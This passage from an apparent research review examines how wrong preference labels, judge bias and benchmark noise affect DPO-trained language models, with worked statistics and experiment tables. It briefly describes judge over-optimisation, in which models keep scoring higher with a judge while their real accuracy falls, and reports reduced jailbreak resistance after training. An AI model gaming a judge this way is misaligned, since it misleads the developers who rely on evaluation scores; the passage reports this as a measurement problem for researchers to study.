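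$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Before training, this formula gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.60, which is correct. Applying the same $q_0$ and $q_1$ to the trained model gives (0.775 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.79, which is further from the truth than the raw score of 0.775. Reusing them is safe only if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, and this stops being true when preference training changes the style of the wrong answers. People would have to grade a new sample from the trained model to re-estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$, and the formula would then give 0.50.

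Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data, though between two unrelated models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, placed Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with shared values of $q_0$ and $q_1$ placed it 33 points behind. A method that used separate human grades for each model correctly placed Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 14 points. Fiedler advises researchers to report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and to weaken their claims when these are low or differ between models.

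The risk of missing a capability loss is greatest when the same judge labels the training data and evaluates the result. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used one judge for both while running DPO on small models with fresh answers throughout training. When the judge was a weak reward model, some trained models beat the SFT model on more than 90% of prompts by that judge's scoring, while their average benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. This is over-optimisation, in which agreement with the judge keeps rising after true quality has started to fall.

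Using a separate judge for evaluation helps only if its biases are different. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a preference for longer answers in three of four judges, and warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), judges also favoured models fine-tuned on text the judges themselves had generated, and the smallest models benefited most.

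Qu and colleagues show that the measured effect of preference training can depend heavily on the judge. They scored eight published Llama-3-8B models, each trained with a different preference method, on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4.1 as the judge because OpenAI had retired the original one. All eight scored below the SFT model, although such methods usually beat SFT on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The DPO model scored 16.3% and the SFT model 26.4%, with margins of error of about two points. We cannot tell from the judge scores alone which of these results is closer to the truth.

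### Benchmarks with checkable answers

Benchmarks with known answers measure task capability more directly, since nobody's taste enters into the grading. These are the most common ones in research on preference optimisation:

| Benchmark | Task | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 14,042 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems with a numerical answer | 1,319 |
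| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions that must pass automatic tests | 164 |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | 541 |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice school science | 1,172 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage | 10,042 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 1,267 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 817 |

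One benchmark is not enough to measure a loss of capability. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Mistral-7B scored highest on GSM8K at a β of 0.02 but did poorly on the logic probes at the same setting. A benchmark also cannot show much loss if the model already scored near chance before preference optimisation. A small base model, for example, may score close to 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing gives.

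Benchmark scores can also change when ability does not, because the grading program has to find an answer in the model's text. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes errors in both directions in one 30-billion-parameter model. After SFT, the model often got stuck repeatedly doubting its own answers, and 33.7% of its MMLU answers ran into the length limit. DPO reduced this to 7.9%, and the MMLU score rose by 15.93 points. The developers attribute the gain to the model finishing more of its answers, not to new knowledge.

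The same DPO run lowered the score on another test, whose prompt told the model to reply with only the letter of its answer. The grading program looked for that letter at the start of the reply. The share of replies that were only a letter was 99% before SFT and 70% after it. It fell to 10% after DPO, because the developers had required the chosen answer in every pair to be longer than the rejected one. On 84 questions about Hong Kong law, the score fell from 89.29% to 77.38%, and 29 replies did not begin with a letter. Ignoring an instruction is a real fault, which IFEval is designed to detect, but the model may have known as much law as before.

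Researchers can look for the cause of a lower score by scoring multiple-choice questions twice, once from the text the model writes and once from the probability it gives to each option. If only the first score falls, the likely cause is the format of the reply or the reasoning before it. As a simple extra check, researchers can count the replies that hit the length limit or that the scoring program could not read.

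### Calibration and distance from the reference model

A model can keep its accuracy and lose its sense of when it is right. The usual measure of this is expected calibration error. Researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Group | Correct | Confidence before DPO | Confidence after DPO |
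|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easier questions | 48 (80%) | 90% | 99% |
| 40 harder questions | 24 (60%) | 60% | 85% |

Before DPO, the gaps are 10 and 0 points, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. After DPO, they are 19 and 25 points, so the error is 21.4 points. Accuracy is 72% both times, so an accuracy benchmark would show no change. But low calibration error does not imply high ability. A model that gave 72% confidence to every answer would have zero error even if it could not tell easy questions from hard ones.

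Distance from the reference model is usually measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Researchers estimate the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging how much more log-probability it gives them than the reference model does. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical. It measures how far the trained model has moved, but not whether the change was good or bad.

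In noise experiments, it matters how far training moves a model from its starting point, because a model trained on flipped labels tends to move less and may keep more of its capability for that reason alone.

### An experiment that isolates the labels

To find out whether wrong labels cause a loss, an experimenter needs to change the labels and keep everything else the same. A good design would include these models:

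| Model | Training labels | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | The starting point |
| Clean | As accurate as possible | Against SFT, the effect of DPO itself |
| Noisy | The same pairs with 10, 20, 30 or 40% flipped at random | Against clean, the effect of wrong labels |
| Reversed | The same pairs, all flipped | Against clean, whether the direction of the labels affects the benchmark at all |
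| Tied | Pairs of equally good answers, with labels from a coin toss | Against SFT, the effect of updates that carry no information about quality |

Comparing only the SFT model with a model trained on noisy labels would not separate the effect of DPO from the effect of the noise. The reversed model is a useful check, and the next section covers results from such models. The tied model tests for damage from near-ties.

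All the DPO models should start from the same SFT model and train for the same number of steps with the same β. This requires keeping the SFT data fixed, because if the developer uses the chosen answers for SFT, flipping labels also changes the starting point.

Labels assumed to be clean need checking, because flipping labels adds to any existing noise. If a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the labels is wrong and the experimenter flips a share $\varepsilon$ at random, the new noise rate is $\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon - 2\varepsilon_0\varepsilon$, since some flips correct wrong labels. Flipping 20% of the labels in a dataset where 25% were already wrong gives a noise rate of 35%. Without a check, the experimenter would report the effect of going from 25% to 35% noise as the effect of going from 0% to 20%.

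The result can also depend heavily on β. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, DPO on Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.2% with β at 0.01 but only 6.6% with β at 0.8, close to the SFT model's 6.8%. Flipping labels at the higher setting would probably seem harmless, because even clean labels had hardly any effect there.

Experimenters should compare the models both after equal training steps and at equal distance from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. The comparison at equal steps shows what happens when a developer trains as usual on worse labels. For the comparison at equal distance, the experimenter saves copies of each model throughout training and compares copies with similar KL. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) similarly selects DPO checkpoints by their average KL and reports results over three seeds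 (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run). Runs matched on distance can still differ in other ways, since a model trained on noisy labels may need more steps to reach the same KL and could memorise more preference pairs as a result.

Measuring a loss of capability requires several training seeds, ideally each with a new random set of flipped labels. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with the weak reward model as judge, benchmark accuracy fell by 12.35 points on average, but the standard deviation between seeds was 14.08. Some runs collapsed and others did not, so a single run could have shown either a severe loss or none.

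### How large a loss can each test reveal?

Every score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. For a share $p$ of correct answers on $n$ independent questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. A win rate of 50% on 50 prompts has a standard error of 7.1 points, so the interval runs from 36% to 64%. A test of that size can detect only a very large change in preference quality. Tests of roughly this size are common. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which studies noisy labels, uses 200 AlpacaEval prompts and 80 from another set, with standard errors of up to 3.5 and 5.6 points.

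If researchers treat two models' scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of either score. But the models normally answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which takes the difference on each question and so removes the variation in difficulty that the models share.

Suppose a clean-label model and a noisy-label model both take GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions. The clean-label model gets 90 questions right that the noisy-label model gets wrong, and the reverse happens on 60, so the clean-label model leads by 30 questions, or 2.3 percentage points. If the clean-label model scores 76%, treating the two scores as independent gives the gap a standard error of 1.7 points, and the gap could easily be chance. The paired standard error depends almost entirely on the 150 questions that only one model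 gets right. It is about √150/1,319, or 0.9 points, which makes the gap statistically significant.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found a rule of thumb: the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. This gives the following thresholds, in percentage points:

| Test | Typical score | Standard error | Significant difference, unpaired | Significant difference, paired |
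|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 50% | 3.9 | 11 | 8 |
| IFEval | 50% | 2.1 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 65% | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

A true loss exactly at the threshold would reach significance only about half the time. A loss has to be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected four times out of five, so the unpaired column also shows roughly the smallest loss that a paired test can reliably detect. A two-point loss in coding would usually go undetected on HumanEval, while a loss of the same size in knowledge would be obvious on MMLU.

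*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) shows how pairing can change whether a fall in score counts as significant. After DPO on 89 pairs, Qwen3-0.6B had a win rate of 83.3% on 24 comparisons, with an interval from 70.8% to 93.8%. Its MMLU score fell from 49.82% to 48.95%, which the paper describes as within noise. If the model took the full test, that is fair for an unpaired comparison, where the standard error is 0.6 points. By Wang's rule, the paired standard error would be about 0.4 points, and the fall of 0.87 points would just reach significance.

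Having the model answer each question several times and averaging the scores also helps, because its answers vary between attempts. In Miller's example, with questions of evenly spread difficulty, two attempts per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the error.

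These formulas assume that questions are independent. When several questions share a passage or are translations of one another, researchers need to treat each group as a unit. Miller found that grouping questions this way tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other recent work finding that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles both pairing and grouping.

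Adding test questions does not reduce the variation between training runs. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, and each set of labels has four runs, the difference between two sets must be at least about 1.7 points to be significant, even on a test with unlimited questions. Making many comparisons also makes false positives more likely. Six benchmarks and four noise rates give 24 comparisons, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 71%.

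A small test will miss most losses of capability, so finding no significant difference does not show that capability is intact. To support a claim of no loss, researchers can decide in advance how large a loss would matter, say one point on MMLU, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses limits of this kind. It also uses a null test that compares two samples from the same model, where any difference found is a fault in the measurement.

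## What happens to task scores when the labels are mostly right?

DPO can raise or lower a model's test scores even when most of the labels are right, so we need to know how ordinary preference data affects scores before we attribute a drop to noise.

Researchers call a loss of task capability from preference training an alignment tax. The term dates back at least to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper for the view that alignment widely impairs calibration, reasoning and accuracy. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with RLHF, a year before DPO appeared. With DPO on newer models, the loss is much less consistent.

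### Gains in some models, losses in others

Qu and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on the same conversations and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. After DPO, both models scored higher on all six benchmarks. The average rose from 62.2% to 65.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 72.6% to 74.1% for Qwen3-8B.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports DPO runs on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with five preference datasets. Lan and colleagues started from finished chat models instead. Each model wrote eight answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one.

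| Starting model | Preference pairs | MMLU | GSM8K | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | UltraFeedback | 62.5 → 63.2 | 49.2 → 55.0 | Qu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | UltraFeedback | 76.0 → 76.5 | 82.2 → 84.5 | Qu and colleagues |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | UltraFeedback | 60.6 → 61.0 | 62.8 → 73.2 | *When Data is the Algorithm* |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | Code preferences | 60.6 → 60.9 | 62.8 → 65.0 | *When Data is the Algorithm* |
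| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Its own answers | 62.4 → 62.7 | 73.4 → 75.5 | Lan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Its own answers | 71.8 → 71.9 | 81.7 → 71.3 | Lan and colleagues |

Scores on MMLU, which measures knowledge, changed by at most about 0.6 points, too little to detect even with a paired test. Scores on school mathematics changed by as much as 10 points in either direction.

The choice of data accounts for some of the variation. On OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the gain on GSM8K ranged from 2.2 points with the code preferences to 11.1 with the best of the five datasets. The code preferences also lowered the score on ARC-Challenge, the school science test, from 55.3% to 52.5%, which is about the smallest difference that would be significant in a paired test on its 1,172 questions. Narrow data may therefore lower a model's scores on other tasks, even if the labels are correct.

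The contrast between the two chat models is harder to attribute to data, since they shared the same prompts, reward model and training settings. The Llama model's gain of 2.1 points on GSM8K could be chance, but the Qwen model's loss of 10.4 points is too large for that. A result from Lan and colleagues suggests that the loss came partly from pushing rejected answers down too hard when they were nearly as good as the chosen ones. Their method, MaPPO, multiplies the rejected answer's part of the margin by the gap between the two rewards, which lies between 0 and 1, so training pushes the rejected answer down much less when the rewards are close. With this change, the Qwen model scored 80.1%, recovering most of the loss.

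One of their pairs shows why this might help. The prompt asks how long a printer that prints 17 pages a minute takes to print 200 pages. Both answers correctly give 12 minutes, and the reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91. DPO pushes the second answer down as hard as it would a wrong one. But MaPPO's success doesn't rule out wrong labels as part of the problem, because pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly probably tend to have small score gaps too, and MaPPO also reduces the influence of those pairs.

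Task scores also depend on the loss function. Qu and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO raised its GSM8K score, while training it on the same dataset with ORPO, which uses no reference model, lowered the score from 82.2% to 67.5%.

### Longer training

A model can also lose capability because training goes on too long. Najafi and Fyshe trained their models for five passes through about 73,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and Orca DPO Pairs. They report that, with every method they tried, models could lose some general accuracy by the end of the fifth pass.

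Picking the checkpoint with the best win rate can make the loss in task scores worse. Across all the DPO runs on Llama-3.2-1B, the highest average on the ten benchmarks was 47.7%, but the checkpoint with the highest win rate averaged 43.7%. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 59.2% and 57.4%. Longer training doesn't reliably improve preference quality either. With β at 0.01, the 1B model's win rate against its own SFT version fell from 44.7% to 11.8% during training.

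*GroupDPO* (2026) reports a more severe collapse when the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B was trained with methods that compare groups of eight answers. One variant's average mathematics score fell from 38.2% after 200 steps to 0.0% after 1,139, and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.7% to 0.0%. Guessing would give about 10% on MMLU-Pro, so the model had probably stopped producing readable answers rather than just forgotten facts. When the loss also rewarded the likelihood of good answers, the same variant at the same β fell only from 50.6% at step 500 to 46.5% at the end.

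Repeated passes give a model more chances to memorise pairs, including any mislabelled ones. But neither study varied the labels, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from label errors.

### Training on answers weaker than the model's own

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, even if it could have written something better than either. They hypothesise that for some pairs, preference training improves the model beyond the quality of the chosen answer, while SFT, which trains the model to imitate that answer, hurts or at best does nothing.

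They first tested this on UltraFeedback. They removed every answer from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, which excluded GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (rated 1103) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (rated 1176), either with DPO on the remaining pairs or with SFT on the chosen answers alone.

The published averages cover eight benchmarks, one of which is AlpacaEval 2, a win rate. Leaving it out gives a cleaner measure of task capability:

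| Model and benchmarks | Before | After DPO | After SFT on chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, all eight | 57.8 | 59.0 | 54.0 |
| 3B, without AlpacaEval 2 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 60.0 |
| 8B, all eight | 63.9 | 64.5 | 56.1 |
| 8B, without AlpacaEval 2 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 62.8 |

DPO raised scores on the checkable tasks by less than a point, whereas SFT lowered them by 3.4 points for the smaller model and 6.6 for the larger. The 8B model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 78.2% to 59.9% when it was trained to imitate the weaker models.

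### Reversing the pairs

These results leave open whether the order of the answers matters or whether any DPO training would have helped. Geng and colleagues checked this first in a toy test, where "quality" means only the number of sections with a bold heading. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with exact numbers of bold sections, trained it on 16,384 examples, and counted the sections in its answers to new prompts:

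| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT made the model's output more like the examples. DPO on the same short answers went far beyond them, until the model put nearly every word in bold. The pairs show that more headings are better, but not how many are too many. Training on pairs whose two answers had equal numbers of headings left the heading count almost unchanged, although that count would not detect other kinds of damage.

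A more realistic test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen answers and a related 3B model's answers as the rejected ones. The 8B model could already produce every chosen answer, so the data contained no better answers for it to imitate.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average of eight benchmarks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 71.8 | 83.7 |
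| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 | 72.2 | 82.9 |
| DPO, its own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 | 72.0 | 84.2 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 | 70.9 | 83.4 |

The order matters, since the reversed pairs lowered the average and the original pairs raised it. The gap of 1.1 points on MMLU is large enough to be significant in a paired test. But the reversal did surprisingly little harm. The model lost only 0.7 points when trained on labels that were more often wrong than right, and the difference on GSM8K between the two orders could easily be chance. Reversing a fifth of the labels in a similar set-up would probably have no detectable effect.

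The training was gentle, which may be part of the reason. Geng and colleagues used lower learning rates than earlier work and made a single pass through the data. They also chose the settings by GSM8K accuracy, and if they did this for the reversed run too, they would have favoured settings that did little damage. (Their β values of 5 and 10 look very restrictive, but they divided each answer's log-probability by its length. For a 500-token answer, a β of 5 on that scale corresponds to 0.01 on the usual one.)

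### Matching data from much stronger models

The largest experiment in the study started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented model trained with SFT but not DPO. The original recipe for its preference data takes about 271,000 prompts and collects answers from 22 models, including GPT-4o and several with around 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o then scores the answers, at a cost of about $10,000.

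Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write all the chosen ones and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write all the rejected ones. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better and used no judge. GPT-4o rated their chosen answers 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for those in the original data. They also built two similar datasets from other small models.

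| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | MMLU | MATH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 67.4 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 68.8 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 69.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 69.8 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

The cheap data did only as well as the expensive data. Its 0.4-point lead comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2, and on the other ten benchmarks both models average 66.1%, up from 61.7% before DPO. Both results are the best of several random seeds, so they are probably slightly too high.

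The "weak" Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was about level with Tülu-3-8B-SFT on average, but it scored 63.1% on MATH, a test of competition problems, where the Tülu model scored 31.2%. The gain on MATH may therefore come partly from good worked solutions. GSM8K is a fairer test because Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored only 66.2% on it, below the Tülu model's 76.0%. DPO with the Qwen model's answers as the chosen ones still raised the Tülu model's score to 79.8%. When the chosen answers came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 75.7%, DPO raised the Tülu model's score to 81.5%, while SFT on the same answers lowered it to 70.3%.

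Some of the pairs show what the model might have learned. In one, a child brings 30 cupcakes to a class of 26 people, including adults. The chosen answer correctly gives four left over, while the rejected answer leaves out the adults and gives six. In other pairs, both models give the right answer but only the larger one explains its reasoning. Learning to explain its reasoning could raise a model's GSM8K score without adding mathematical knowledge.

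Coding ability did not clearly decline. HumanEval scores fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points with all four datasets, a change far too small for a test of 164 questions to detect, and scores on a stricter version of the test rose with three of them. The recipe also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its average score from 50.0% to 55.0%, compared with 54.8% for that model's original preference data.

Developers have since used the idea in full-scale training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes chosen answers that no longer helped the model through SFT but became useful again when paired with worse ones. Geng and Lambert note in their slides on that work, *Research in the Wild* (2026), that the developers of SmolLM3, another open model, arrived at a similar set-up. They also list side effects, such as models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, and report that one SFT model scored lower than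 another but ended up far ahead of it after DPO. The score before DPO is therefore a poor guide to the score after it, which matters to anyone measuring an alignment tax.

### When a correct order does not help

Geng and colleagues tested how large the delta needs to be by building 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model always supplied the chosen answer. Performance improved as the average gap in GPT-4o's scores widened, up to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, and then levelled off.

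Two datasets made Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers. The 32B model wrote the rejected answers in one dataset, and the 14B model wrote them in the other. All three models were much stronger than the one being trained. The chosen and rejected answers both became less likely during training (the likelihood displacement described earlier), and the researchers suggest that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour.

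A small gap can't be the whole explanation. Average gaps add up, so the gap between the 32B and 14B models must be smaller than the gap between the 72B and 14B models, yet pairs from the 32B and 14B models did no harm. Geng and colleagues leave open what else a useful delta requires.

Labels can also be right for one ability and wrong for another. After DPO on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, Tülu-3-8B-SFT still refused openly unsafe requests, but its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is itself less resistant to jailbreaks than the 1.5B model (57.6% against 71.1%), so the rule that the larger model is better was backwards for this ability. This is only part of the explanation, because the original Tülu 3 data also lowered resistance, to 79.1%, and so did the Llama pairs, even though the larger Llama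 model was the more resistant of the two. The researchers suspect the prompts, which all these datasets share.

Results on smaller models are less encouraging. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with five datasets, each built from a single pair of models. The average gain over seven benchmarks was 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 for a dataset that mixed many sources. Most of the 0.55-point gain came from IFEval. The average GSM8K score did not change, and the HumanEval score fell by half a point, which is well within noise.

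### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, one of the simplest learning methods. Each question is a random point in a space with many dimensions, and the right answer is yes or no depending on which side of a plane the point lies. A model is a guess at where that plane is, and we can picture it as an arrow at right angles to the guessed plane. It makes mistakes on the points between its plane and the true one. Its error rate is therefore the angle between its arrow and the true plane's arrow, divided by 180 degrees. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time is off by 36 degrees.

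A student model learns from two teacher models, both of which may be weaker than the student. On every question, the stronger teacher's answer counts as chosen and the weaker teacher's as rejected.

When the teachers agree, the push towards one teacher's answer cancels the push away from the other's. When they disagree, the student's arrow moves to favour the better teacher's answer. Averaged over all questions, it moves in the direction of the better teacher's arrow minus the weaker teacher's arrow. Each teacher's arrow has a part that points along the truth and a part that is error. The better teacher's arrow has a larger part along the truth, so the difference always points partly along the truth, however bad both teachers are. It also contains a mixture of their errors.

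The student improves, with high probability, if training stops in time and

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle > 0$$

Here $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines of the angles that the vectors of the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the student make with the true vector. All the vectors have length one, and $e_c$, $e_r$ and $e_0$ are the error parts of the two teachers' and the student's vectors. Angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures how far two vectors point the same way.

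The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The second term measures whether the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so this term is usually close to zero.

In an example from Geng and colleagues, a student is 80% accurate and its two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. The useful signal is 0.279 × 0.345 = 0.096, while the other term is typically about 0.013 in size.

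The improvement is tiny, however. If all the errors are exactly at right angles, stopping training at the best moment raises the student's accuracy from 80% to 80.2%. If training never stopped, the student's arrow would turn towards the difference between the teachers, and its accuracy would fall to about 57%, below either teacher's. The loss in the proof lacks DPO's reference model and the weight that fades as the margin grows, so a model trained with DPO should not drift as freely. The theorem explains how weak pairs can point a model in the right direction, but it does not account for a gain of five points on GSM8K.

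The assumption about errors may also fail for real models. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share many misconceptions. If the student and the better teacher share a mistake that the weaker teacher does not make, the pairs reinforce that mistake.

### Poor answers and wrong labels

The experiments support the earlier distinction between poor answers and wrong labels. DPO usually improved the model when poor answers were ranked correctly, but it made the model worse when the same answers were ranked incorrectly. The lower scores after SFT also show that training a model to copy weak chosen answers, as some developers do before DPO, can reduce its task capability.

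The theorem holds even with wrong labels and poor answers, as long as the chosen answer is right more often than the rejected one. In the example with teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the better teacher is the one that is wrong on about 39% of the questions where they disagree.

The Tülu experiment had wrong labels too, because a 1.5B model sometimes writes a better answer than a 3B model. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the pairs, its labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of them. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT again with GPT-4o's labels. Its average on the ten benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2 was 66.2%, compared with 66.1% under the size rule, with some scores higher and others lower. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 36.1% to 29.9%. The researchers attribute the drop to GPT-4o's bias toward long answers, which made the model wordier and lowered its score after the length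 correction.

Changing almost a fifth of the labels therefore did not change average task capability. But GPT-4o makes mistakes, so the new labels were not necessarily more accurate. The disagreements also probably fell mostly on close pairs, where the choice of label matters least, whereas random flips would affect clear-cut pairs just as often.

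## How much harm do wrong labels do?

The direct way to measure the harm is to reverse a known share of the labels in a dataset, train a model on it, and compare that model with one trained on the original labels. Several groups have done this, but nearly all measured preference quality rather than task capability. The fullest evidence on task capability comes from an experiment in which the wrong labels came from weak judges.

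### Random flips and win rates

Gao and colleagues (2024) ran one of the earlier experiments, using T5-Large. This model has only 770 million parameters and belongs to an older family than today's chat models, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest. They fine-tuned one copy to summarise Reddit posts and another to answer the helpfulness prompts in HH-RLHF. Each copy then wrote eight answers per prompt, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs.

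Their "gold" judge was a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human preferences for the same task. It supplied the correct labels and later decided which answers won. The researchers then corrupted the labels in three ways:

- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise follows the formula for near-ties given earlier, so it mostly affects pairs with similar scores.
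- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each answer's score before comparing the two, which imitates an imperfect reward model.

The experiments tested each kind of noise at rates from 5% to 50% and measured win rates against the SFT model over five to ten runs. When the noise rate was below 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points lowered it by 20 to 30. Models trained at 45% noise still beat the SFT model on more than half the prompts, but those trained at 50% lost to it. The slow decline followed by a steep one resembles the theoretical result for well-separated answers.

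At the same noise rate, the three kinds of noise did about equal harm. This is surprising, because a mistake about two nearly equal answers should matter less than a mistake about a clear winner. A difference may exist but be too small to detect with this number of runs.

The result at 50% may arise because a model can pick up accidental patterns even from random labels, which push it in no particular direction on average. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), reward models trained on HH-RLHF with half the labels swapped ordered answers by length rather than scoring them randomly.

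Newer models show a similar pattern. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with β at 0.01, using three seeds for each noise rate. The opponent was the same model trained with DPO on unflipped labels:

| Labels flipped | Win rate against clean-label DPO |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 45.9% |
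| 20% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% |

The model trained on 30% flipped labels was probably still better than one with no preference training. *PLC-DPO* used the same SFT model and judge. In its tests, the SFT model won only 21.6% of comparisons with a DPO model trained on clean labels, though that DPO model had trained for one pass through the data instead of two.

Flipped labels can also do considerable harm to larger models. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. Flipping 20% of the UltraFeedback labels lowered the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.1% to 25.1%.

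A developer could easily overlook moderate label noise. When *Aligning to Illusions* swapped 10% of the labels, a reward model's accuracy on pairs fell by only 0.9 points, although its average margin was already shrinking.

### Filtering and stronger regularisation

Gao and colleagues also tested ways of limiting the harm, including discarding pairs with similar scores. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the gap between each pair's scores into a confidence, and kept only pairs whose confidence exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which requires a gap of at least 1.39, removed more than half the pairs.

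Filtering at about this level improved win rates on both tasks at every rate of stochastic or Gaussian noise, because those errors are concentrated in close pairs. It did not help with random noise, which affects close and clear-cut pairs equally, so filtering left the noise rate unchanged. A threshold of 0.99 hurt in every case because too few pairs were left.

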